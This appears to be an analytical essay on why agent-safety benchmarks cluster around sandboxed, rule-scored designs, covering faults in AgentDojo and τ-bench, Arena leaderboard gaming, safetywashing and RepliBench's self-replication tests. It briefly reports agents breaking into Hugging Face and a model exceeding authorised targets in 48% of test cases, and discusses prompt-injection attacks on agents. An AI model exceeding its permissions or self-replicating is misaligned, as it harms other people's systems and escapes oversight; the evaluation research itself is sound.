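
Reusing an environment makes some experiments much easier to interpret. Ma and colleagues could attribute PIGuard's failures to the new attacks because the environment had not changed.

Reusing an environment saves money, and it also frees a team to study questions it otherwise couldn't. Ma and colleagues already had a working environment, so they could concentrate on ten defences and five models. They found that attacks were much more successful when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message said. This finding about how people give instructions didn't require new simulated applications.

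Popular code also has more users who may find its faults. CAISI repaired faults in AgentDojo, and the maintainers of the original accepted most of the repairs, which helped later users. A fault in a benchmark that only its developers run might never be found.

### Faults that pass from one benchmark to the next

Faults in a heavily used environment can take a long time to find. More than a year after AgentDojo's release, Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported tasks in which the planted instruction replaced information that the agent needed. In one, it overwrote the items and amounts on a bill, so no agent could have paid the bill correctly. They also reported a check that failed an agent for sending a second message, even if it had sent the right summary.

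After Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected faults in AgentDojo, GPT-4o's completion rate under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. The original had made attacks look more disruptive than they were. They published the corrected version in October 2025 as a separate copy, which helps only researchers who switch to it. A year later, *SecPO* still used version 1.2.1, which predates the corrections.

Other faults were in the tools. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something in the environment and found that at least five did not work as described. For example, the car-rental tool repeats the end time in its success message but never stores it, so a check of the stored booking can't show whether the agent chose the right end time. AutoDojo includes the travel suite and leaves its environment unchanged, so it probably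 has the same fault.

The best-known fault of this kind is in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which scores an agent by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. In some tasks the agent should refuse, such as when a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also leaves it in the correct state.

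*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that returned immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that printed all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

This fault becomes more serious when researchers turn τ-bench into a safety test. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect safety score and appear to complete 38% of the airline tasks, so a defence that blocked nearly everything could look like a reasonable compromise between safety and usefulness. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added attacks to τ-bench, one detector stopped them all but left GPT-4o completing only 6.9% of tasks when there was no attack. An agent that does nothing scores close to that on the retail tasks, so the detector had made GPT-4o almost useless.

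Authors can catch this problem before they reuse an environment by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score. The test costs almost nothing because the agent makes no model calls, but it would miss some faults. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a tool in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds mobile data to a suspended phone line although its description says the line must be active. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers that fault, so it would appear only if an agent took a different route.

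Shared environments also make agreement between benchmarks less informative. If a defence does well on AgentDojo and on two extensions that keep AgentDojo's tasks and tools, all three results may depend on the same fault in those tasks or tools. A test in an independently built environment would be stronger evidence, even if it had fewer cases.

### Buyers who want a harder version

People who commission tests also ask for variants. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Axios doesn't name the customer or the benchmark, and one request is weak evidence about the wider market. But it suggests that some buyers, like academic authors, would rather extend a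 test they know than build a new one.

The harder version would be expensive to build. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said his team would have to buy information about unpublished vulnerabilities in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices. Each vulnerability would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million. According to Axios, one AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but it could harm outsiders, which closed environments are meant to prevent.

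## What leaderboards and company announcements reward

Researchers who build on a familiar environment can also expect more people to notice their work. A benchmark's most visible success is to appear on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score, or in a company's announcement of a new model. Some designs suit leaderboards and announcements much better than others.

### What a leaderboard needs

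A ranking requires one number per model. Yu and colleagues note that a conventional benchmark reduces performance to a single score and treats the top scorers as the state of the art. A benchmark that measures both safety and useful work produces two numbers, and the safest agent may not be the most useful. Measuring only safety avoids that problem, which may be one reason 24 of the 40 benchmarks surveyed by Li and colleagues do so.

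The people who run a leaderboard have to test each new model soon after its release. Rule-based scoring lets them do so without recruiting anyone, and a sandbox with a short list of tools works with most models. Tests that demand more of a model tend to compare fewer models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. They obtained scores for all 22 on InjecAgent, but for 19 on AgentHarm and five on AgentDojo, which both require built-in support for calling tools.

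A leaderboard can also rank models only if their scores differ. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, blames much of benchmark saturation on pass/fail scoring, though the usual remedy is a harder version of the benchmark. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the top ten agents have different contest scores but tie when graded against the median human. In a re-run of another benchmark, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests did not measure.

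Hu studied ability, which has natural scales such as a program's speed or a contest score, but harm has no such scale. Suppose agent A forwards a newsletter to a stranger in 12 runs out of 100 and agent B leaks a password in 2. Pass/fail scoring makes A look six times as dangerous. If a leaked password counts as much as five newsletters, A still looks worse, by 12 points to 10. If it counts as much as ten, B looks worse, by 20 to 12. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides the ranking, and a company that loses its place will dispute the weight.

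Long observation is a poor fit for leaderboards because models change quickly. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. A ten-week observation of a Mythos 5.1 agent at work would have ended just as the model's successor came out. Expert judgement has a similar problem, since the same experts would have to be available to judge every new model by the same standards.

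A single number can also reward the wrong behaviour. R-Judge, another of the four benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and label the unsafe ones. Its main score is F1, which gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls every record unsafe scores

2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Youting Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, even though all five could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, would give the model that always answers "unsafe" only 0.5. It is also a single number, so a leaderboard could report it just as easily.

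### Benchmarks in the 2025 announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. A reader who wants to compare two companies' models will often find no benchmark in common.

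None of the 231 benchmarks in the study tested safety. Companies usually put safety results in system cards, which the study left out because it was about how developers advertise models to the public. That practice may be changing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on safety and alignment after its sections on performance.

Companies increasingly write the benchmarks too. Industry employed 43.9% of benchmark authors overall and 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025, while academia employed 39.0% overall and 33.0% for 2025. Among benchmarks Western developers used, industry's share was 52.3% overall and 64.5% for 2025. These figures come from one year of announcements, so part of the difference may arise because companies notice academic benchmarks later than their own. In 36 cases, a developer tested its model on a benchmark it had fully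 or partly created.

Baack and colleagues also found that criticism did little to reduce a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report. Benchmark authors who want publicity therefore have little reason to spend time fixing errors.

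### Safety tests in system cards

The contents list of an Anthropic system card from June 2026 has twelve kinds of safety test before the section on prompt injection. They cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections and the malicious use of agents. Only one heading includes the name of a public benchmark, BBQ, which is a set of questions about social stereotypes that a model answers without using tools. Headings are a rough guide, since a company can put outside material into its own tests, but most of the twelve appear to be internal. This fits what benchmark developers in industry told interviewers about relying on internal tests.

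Outside benchmarks get more attention in the part on prompt injection. In its summary of the Mythos 5 results, Anthropic highlights the best result yet on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In the summary for Mythos 5.1, it calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. In an earlier Claude card, Anthropic gave Gray Swan's test of tool use its own heading. These results suit a summary because each fits in a sentence and can be compared with the previous model's.

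The same cards describe more demanding tests. The June card lists attacks by outside specialists and a live bug bounty, which pays people who find faults. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a report on the model's capabilities by the independent evaluator METR among the contents of the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic evidently pays for tests that are slow and hard to repeat, but it doesn't get them from published benchmarks.

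VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection results of three companies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on two evaluations, Agent JSK and PlugInject, but didn't break them down by the setting an agent works in or show what happens when an attacker tries repeatedly. For the earlier GPT-5, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of attacks by over 400 outside testers. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its previous models but published no absolute attack success rates, so readers can't tell whether the rate fell from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 date from late 2025, and both companies may report more about their newer models.

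Researchers who build ability benchmarks have a better chance of seeing them in a company's announcement than those who build safety benchmarks. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic reports the best results so far on several third-party ability benchmarks. An academic who builds a safety benchmark in the hope of similar attention will probably be disappointed. That hope could still influence the benchmark's design, but a leaderboard that other researchers use is a more realistic goal.

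### How companies can raise a score

The best-documented case of leaderboard gaming concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a formula close to the one used for chess ratings. A model with score *s*₁ should beat a model with score *s*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*s*₂ − *s*₁)/400))

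A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. Arena published a score only for the version a company released, so a company could test many versions and keep the best.

A company can gain from luck alone by entering several identical copies of a model and reporting only the highest score. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of σ, the highest exceeds the model's true score by an average of 0.56σ with two copies, 1.54σ with ten and about 2σ with 27. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which makes σ about 11. Entering 27 copies would therefore add about 21 points on average, a lead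 that normally corresponds to winning 53% of the votes against another model.

Arena replied that the two scores were within the expected noise. They were, but a company that keeps the higher score benefits from the noise. Arena's stronger objection was that Singh and colleagues' simulated estimates of the benefit of private testing depend on how much they assumed the variants would differ. Their paper puts the benefit at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that new votes gradually remove even that. The evidence from identical copies also suggests a modest effect.

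Variants that really differ can rank far apart. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena sees no harm in helping a company find its better version, but Willison objected that the practice encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how their other attempts performed. Meta had gone further and entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters. In a statement Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

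Arena has since tightened its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that Arena publish every score permanently and set a public limit on private variants. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

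"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that popular companies receive more of Chatbot Arena's data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Training a model partly on this data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and is judged by a model, so the gain is weak evidence about Arena's own leaderboard. But most safety benchmarks also have fixed tasks, so training on similar material could raise their scores too.

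Publishing only the best of several results could distort a safety benchmark more than it distorts Arena, because a fixed test gets no new votes to correct a lucky score. For example, if an agent obeys 10% of planted instructions and a company runs ten identical copies of it on a 50-case benchmark, the best result would be about 4% on average. Readers could allow for this if the company stated how many versions it had tested.

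### When a safety score rises with ability

A company can also improve some safety scores without working on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used that word for presenting gains in ability as progress in safety. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks into one ability score per model, using the weights that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then measured the rank correlation between the ability score and the score on each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer.

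| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear version | Answering when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous version | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −0.37 |
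| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. BBQ included its clear version only as a contrast to the ambiguous one, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind had used the clear version as a safety metric.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be valid, because some kinds of safety may really improve as models become more capable. But a better score on it is weak evidence of any special effort on safety. The 2024 study covered mostly question-and-answer tests. For agents, Li and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are instead easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

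In the 2026 follow-up by Youting Wang and colleagues, the correlation between R-Judge and the general-knowledge test MMLU depended heavily on how R-Judge was scored. It was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe. The second correlation had been 0.85 with their first nine models, so a study of a few models can easily mislead.

A combined score for completion and safety, like ST-WebAgentBench's, is one of the more demanding design choices, but it can rise without the agent becoming more careful. An agent that completes 40% of its tasks and breaks a policy in a quarter of those would score 30%. If its successor completes 80% and breaks policies at the same rate, it would score 60%. Reporting completion and violations separately would prevent this misunderstanding, but a leaderboard would then have to rank agents on two numbers.

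### When rankings remain informative

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts the usual criticisms, including gaming and bias, but points out that competition on benchmarks has driven much of the field's progress.

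His main evidence is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even when scores don't. For about a decade, researchers competed to classify the pictures in a collection called ImageNet. Others later built ImageNot, a noisy web dataset that resembled ImageNet only in size, and trained the main models of that period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

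Hardt thinks this stability has weakened for language models. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Modern leaderboards also combine many tasks, and adding weak models can change the order at the top. For example, if agent A beats agent B on planted instructions and harmful requests, while B beats A on privacy, A leads on average rank. If two weak agents are then added that place below both on the first two tests but between B and A on privacy, A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, while B's stay at 2, 2 and 1. B takes the lead although neither agent has changed. Hardt also worries that models may become better than the people or models that judge them.

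To correct for unequal preparation, he recommends training every model on the same task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieved a similar effect without a separate training set, and rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became more alike. This remedy suits safety benchmarks less well, because users get the model as released. If that model hasn't learned to resist planted instructions, extra training before the test would hide a fault that affects them.

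Rankings based on a mix of tasks were unreliable even before chatbots. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that the top model changed depending on which tasks were chosen, although weak models seldom reached the top five whichever tasks were used. A leaderboard may be reliable enough to rule out weak models even when it can't identify the best one.

Agent safety rankings seem to carry over only between tests of similar behaviour. In the follow-up study, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm's harmful requests but the second most vulnerable to InjecAgent's planted instructions. AgentHarm results matched those of a separate jailbreak test much more closely. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge, though with only 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Separate leaderboards for separate dangers would therefore be easier to defend than one for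 "agent safety".

Even a stable ranking doesn't show how often each agent behaves unsafely, and the safest agent on the list may still do so too often. But a shared leaderboard tests every model under the same conditions, whereas readers could compare little across the 2025 announcements because each company chose its own tests.

### Flattering tests or easy ones

Companies might choose benchmarks because their models do well on them or because the benchmarks are easy to run. The two most popular benchmarks of 2025 are both easy to run. AIME has 30 questions with whole-number answers, and GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions. But ease can't explain why 146 of the 231 benchmarks were each used by only one developer, since a public test that is easy for one company to run is just as easy for its rivals.

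Companies describe benchmarks in ways that resemble marketing. The LiveCodeBench paper presents the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it described it that way. Others listed it under reasoning or agents, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A company may relabel a benchmark to flatter its model, or because it is addressing different customers.

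Bug bounties and thousands of hours of outside attacks are demanding safety tests, and system cards include results unfavourable to the companies that publish them. In the Mythos 5 summary, Anthropic acknowledged problems with child safety and rated the model's resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of earlier models. Still, the company decides which tests to describe and which results to put in the summary.

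A company that chooses benchmarks only for ease would report a cheap test even if its model did badly on it, whereas a company that wants to look good would leave it out. Outsiders can check which motive fits by running the public benchmarks a company omitted and comparing the model's rank on them with its rank on the reported ones. If the model consistently ranks worse on the omitted benchmarks, and they cost no more to run, the wish to look good is the better explanation. Companies dropping benchmarks after bad scores would also be evidence of this.

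Baack and colleagues have published records of what each developer reported on ability benchmarks in 2025, so half of the comparison already exists. Someone would first have to compile the same record for safety benchmarks from system cards. Companies could make the comparison more reliable by naming the tests they will report before they know the results.

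## Do incentives explain the concentration?

A convenient design can save authors money, let them publish sooner, fit an environment reviewers already know, and suit a leaderboard. But they may have chosen it for other reasons. Incentives explain the concentration only if authors would have built something different under different incentives.

The argument that they would has four premises:

1. Most agent-safety benchmarks share a few design choices.
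2. Those choices cost authors less than the alternatives.
3. Authors of demanding designs don't earn enough extra credit to cover the extra cost.
4. Authors respond to this difference, or authors who choose convenient designs publish more and so spread their methods.

If all four are true, convenient designs would be common even if every author thought demanding ones were better. The argument may hold for only some design choices, so each needs its own check.

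### Testing the premises

Benchmark designs are most concentrated in their choice of environment, which is also where authors save the most work. After two corrections to the survey by Li and colleagues, 35 of the 40 benchmarks are sandboxed. Setting up real software can take hours of skilled work per task.

Cost explains rule-based scoring and safety-only measurement less well, because model judges are now cheap and measuring useful work adds little to the cost of a benchmark like AgentDojo. Leaving out useful work saves more in a benchmark of harmful requests, because measuring it would require writing a set of legitimate tasks from scratch.

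There is little evidence on rewards. Li and colleagues record that three of the five benchmarks they class as containerised or live have passed peer review, compared with 14 of the other 35. If AgentDojo is counted as sandboxed instead, the figures become two of four and 15 of 36. With so few demanding benchmarks, the true difference could be large, small or negative, and the survey doesn't show how many papers conferences rejected. Even if demanding designs passed peer review 50% more often, that would only make up for projects taking 50% longer.

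Authors respond to some rules, such as NeurIPS's metadata requirements. But the reasons they give for their designs are often unrelated to convenience. WASP cites protecting real users and EmailBench cites privacy, although PaperBench does cite cost. Stated reasons are weak evidence either way, because few authors would write that they wanted a quick publication. If convenient designs spread by selection, as in Smaldino and McElreath's model, authors could be sincere about their reasons.

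### How much credit a slow project needs

An invented example shows how large the difference in rewards would have to be. Suppose a convenient benchmark takes a team 3 months and has a 30% chance of acceptance, while a demanding one takes 12 months and has a 40% chance. A team that works only on projects that take *t* months and have probability *p* of acceptance publishes, on average, 12*p*/*t* papers a year.

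| Project | Months | Chance of acceptance | Accepted papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient | 3 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Demanding | 12 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Demanding, certain of acceptance | 12 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Demanding, faster to build | 4 | 40% | 1.2 |

A higher acceptance rate can't close the gap, because a team building demanding benchmarks would publish only one paper a year even if none were rejected. Conferences that want more demanding benchmarks therefore can't get them just by reviewing them more leniently. Giving each demanding paper three times as much credit would close the gap, as would cutting building time from 12 months to 4.

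A benchmark could earn triple credit, since one that many researchers use may do more for a career than three that they ignore. AgentDojo became more popular than the simpler InjecAgent. But an author can't know in advance which benchmark will become popular.

The risk also matters to people with short contracts. A doctoral student with one year left could try four convenient projects, with a 76% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.7⁴), or one demanding project, with a 40% chance. Extra credit for an accepted paper wouldn't help a student who ended the year without one.

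Reusing the demanding environment would help, though slowly. Suppose the first paper takes 12 months, each later paper based on the same environment takes 3, and each still has a 40% chance of acceptance. The team would need to write nine papers in three years to average 1.2 acceptances a year. Other groups may write many of those papers, which would give the original team citations but not publications.

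Faster tools change the team's choice only if they speed up demanding designs more than convenient ones. If AI halved the building time for both, the team could publish 2.4 papers a year with convenient designs or 0.8 with demanding ones, still a ratio of three to one.

The example ignores that teams resubmit rejected papers, work on several projects at once and care about things other than publication. Resubmission would slightly widen the gap. If every project eventually led to a paper and resubmitting took no time, a team could publish four convenient benchmarks a year or one demanding one. The estimates of 3 and 12 months are also guesses, and the result depends heavily on their ratio. If a demanding benchmark took only twice as long as a convenient one, it would need one and a half times the credit per paper to be equally rewarding.

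### Benchmarks as public goods

Once a team builds a good benchmark, rival researchers, companies and regulators can all use the results without paying for it, and one group's use takes nothing away from another's. Economists call this a public good and expect private producers to supply too little of it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to AI benchmarks.

In this model, the best level of investment *I* for society maximises the benchmark's total value minus its cost. The producer pays the whole cost but captures only a share α (between 0 and 1) of the value. The producer therefore stops investing when its share of the value added by another unit of work no longer covers that unit's cost, although the unit would still be worthwhile for society.

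Suppose investing *I* units costs *I* and creates a total value of 8√*I*. Another unit of investment then adds 4/√*I* in value, which equals its cost of 1 when *I* is 16. A producer who captures a quarter of the value gains only 1/√*I* from another unit, so the producer stops investing when *I* is 1.

| Producer's share (α) | Investment | Total value | Total value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
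| 0.50 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 1.00 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

In this example, investment rises with the square of the producer's share, α, so a producer who captures a quarter of the value invests a sixteenth of the socially optimal amount. Other value and cost curves would give a different gap. The size of α has to be measured, and Esposito and Zhang list it among the open questions. They assume that α is below 1, and underinvestment follows directly from that assumption, so their model can't show how serious the problem is.

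The model also concerns how much producers invest, not which design they choose. A team with a small budget could spend it on a thousand simulated emails or on a handful of tests with a real account. Low investment explains convenient designs only if we also assume that a demanding design is worthless without a large investment.

With that addition, the same numbers describe a choice between two designs. A convenient benchmark costs 1 and is worth 8 to society, and a demanding one costs 16 and is worth 32. After costs, society gains more from the demanding one (16 against 7). A producer who receives a quarter of the value to society would gain 1 from the convenient design and lose 8 on the demanding one. The producer would prefer the demanding design only with a share above 62.5%.

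As their second mechanism, Esposito and Zhang argue that AI companies have reason to influence benchmarks so that the tasks favour their own models, and that this incentive grows with the stakes. That would produce different benchmarks for different companies rather than a common design, which fits the 2025 announcements, where most benchmarks were used by only one developer. The mechanism doesn't explain why researchers with no model to sell would all choose simulated tools.

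Esposito and Zhang's data come from micro1, a company that supplies expert evaluators to AI developers. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the company's page for the paper. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper he wrote with micro1's chief executive, argues that AI development will keep needing structured human work, which is what micro1 sells.

The data cover over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for those doing the easiest quarter, which supports the claim that difficult test questions cost more to write. The data don't measure the share of a benchmark's value that its authors capture, and the algebra doesn't depend on these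 pay figures. The suggestion that current rates may underpay expert evaluators warrants more caution, since micro1 would benefit if public institutes hired more of them.

### How quickly a benchmark loses value

Investment in a benchmark also wears out. Esposito and Zhang call a benchmark's ability to tell leading models apart its validity, *B*, and describe how it changes from one period to the next:

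*B*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)*B*ₜ + *A*

Here δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses, and *A* is what its maintainers add with new tasks and repairs. The loss grows as AI models improve and as the tasks leak into training data. In the model, the variance of the random error in scores is proportional to 1/*B*². A benchmark that lost half its validity each year and got no new tasks or repairs would have four times the original variance after one year and 16 times after two.

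FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how fast this can happen. The research organisation Epoch AI launched this set of 50 research-level mathematics problems in July 2025. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article, professors and postdoctoral researchers each did several weeks of research to produce a problem, and the best score at launch was about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, which would be 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private.

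GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated 14 months after launch.

The first and last scores come from different versions of the benchmark. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty. Some of the early failures may have been due to these faults, although models clearly improved a great deal. The revision is also an example of the term *A*, because repairs made the remaining problems more informative while models were making them less so by solving them.

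The equation leaves out that a benchmark can also be too hard to be useful. In July 2025 most leading models scored zero on Tier 4, so it could hardly separate them. It became more informative as they improved, then less informative once they had solved nearly all of it. Esposito and Zhang allow for this elsewhere in their framework, where a task separates AI models best when its difficulty matches their ability. But their depreciation term only lowers validity.

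They also assume that harder tasks need scarcer experts and so cost more to replace. The successor to Tier 4 suggests a way to avoid relying on such experts. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 open problems that Bloom picked from 652 on an existing website. A computer checks each proof, so nobody has to know the answer beforehand. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the four other models scored zero. With a budget of $300 per problem, a run can cost up to $20,400 per model.

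Slow projects are less attractive when benchmarks quickly stop separating models. Suppose planted instructions can separate models for 14 months after they are written. If authors write them at the start, a benchmark that takes 3 months to build will be informative for 11 months after release, and one that takes 12 months will be informative for only 2. Authors can avoid most of this loss by building the environment first and writing the planted instructions last, because a realistic mail server stays realistic when models get better at resisting a particular message.

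Safety benchmarks also keep some value after they no longer distinguish between models. If every leading agent resisted a set of attacks, the set would have almost no validity in Esposito and Zhang's sense, but a company could still use it to check whether an update had reintroduced an old weakness.

### Reasons to keep tests closed

Researchers might choose closed environments even without financial or publishing incentives, because closed tests are repeatable and safe. Recent tests strengthen the safety argument. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The tasks encouraged this behaviour, so the 48% figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary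 use. Still, a researcher who gave such a model access to real systems would be taking a serious risk with other people's property.

This explains why live tests are rare. It doesn't explain why 35 benchmarks are sandboxed and only four are containerised, because a well-isolated container can also protect outsiders and start every run from the same state. It also doesn't explain why authors don't measure useful work, which they could do just as safely. This leaves more for incentives to explain in the choice between simulated and real software than in the choice between closed and live tests.

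The field is also young. Li and colleagues found two agent-safety benchmarks from 2023, and by early 2026 there were 40. Researchers can reasonably look for a new danger with a quick test before taking a year to build a realistic one. All six benchmarks that test agents' own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, date from 2025 or 2026, so their simple environments may be a first step.

If youth were the main cause, the common choices should become less common as the field matures. The years and codings in the survey's appendix, with the two corrections to the environment column, allow a rough check:

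| Common choice | 2023–2024 (13 benchmarks) | 2025–early 2026 (27 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed environment | 11 (85%) | 24 (89%) |
| Limited set of tools | 10 (77%) | 16 (59%) |
| Rule-based scoring only | 7 (54%) | 21 (78%) |
| Safety-only | 7 (54%) | 17 (63%) |

Of the four design choices, only the limited set of tools became less common. All seven benchmarks with open-ended tools date from 2025 or later, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The other three choices became slightly more common, but the samples are too small to establish a trend. Researchers also moved into new subjects during this period, and each new subject may start with simple tests, which would hide progress in the older ones. The field's youth could therefore still explain the concentration, but three years of benchmarks provide little evidence that it does.

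The scoring figures are also hard to explain by cost. Model judges have become cheap, yet a larger share of the newer benchmarks use only rules for scoring. Authors may choose rules more for consistent verdicts than to save money, or they may be copying earlier benchmarks.

### RepliBench and the limits of money

Some dangers can't be tested live, because a successful test would cause the harm it was meant to measure. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2025, tests for one such danger. Its 86 tasks test whether an agent could copy itself to other computers, which includes stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), setting itself up on new machines and staying there. Li and colleagues class it as sandboxed, rule-based and safety-only, with open-ended tools.

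RepliBench is evidence against the view that money is the main obstacle. The institute that built it has public funding and doesn't depend on conference papers to survive, yet it made three of the four common choices. A larger budget would not have made it reasonable to let an agent spread across real networks.

RepliBench is weaker evidence against other parts of the incentive argument. A government institute has its own reasons to be cautious, including embarrassment and legal liability, and its staff still have limited time. The safety-only label also means little, since self-replication is not a task the agent should do well. The sandboxed label may also understate the benchmark's realism. Agents with open-ended tools usually need a real operating system, and if RepliBench provides one in isolation, it belongs with the containerised benchmarks. The institute would then have provided more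 realism than most authors do, stopping short only of live testing.

A minority of the surveyed benchmarks test dangers of this kind. Of the 34 benchmarks left after excluding all six that test agents' own tendencies, 29 are sandboxed. Many of these 29 test planted instructions or leaks of private data, which researchers can study with accounts they control, as LivePI did.

### What would separate the explanations

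The explanations differ in what they predict when circumstances change.

| Explanation | If building costs fall | If grants pay for shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Authors respond to cost and credit | Containers and open-ended tools spread, provided demanding designs get cheaper faster than convenient ones | Authors adopt the funded environments |
| Closed tests are safe and repeatable | Live tests stay rare; containers may spread | Live tests increase only if the money pays for isolation and monitoring |
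| The field is young | Demanding designs spread at about the rate they would have anyway | The oldest subjects change first, with or without grants |
| Some dangers can't be tested live | Tests of self-replication stay closed; other subjects may change | The same |

Live tests do little to distinguish these explanations, because nearly all of them predict that live tests will remain rare. The use of containers is more informative, especially in tests of planted instructions, where a container is safe and the subject is relatively old. If building costs fell sharply and authors still simulated their inboxes, their familiarity with existing environments would be a better explanation than cost.

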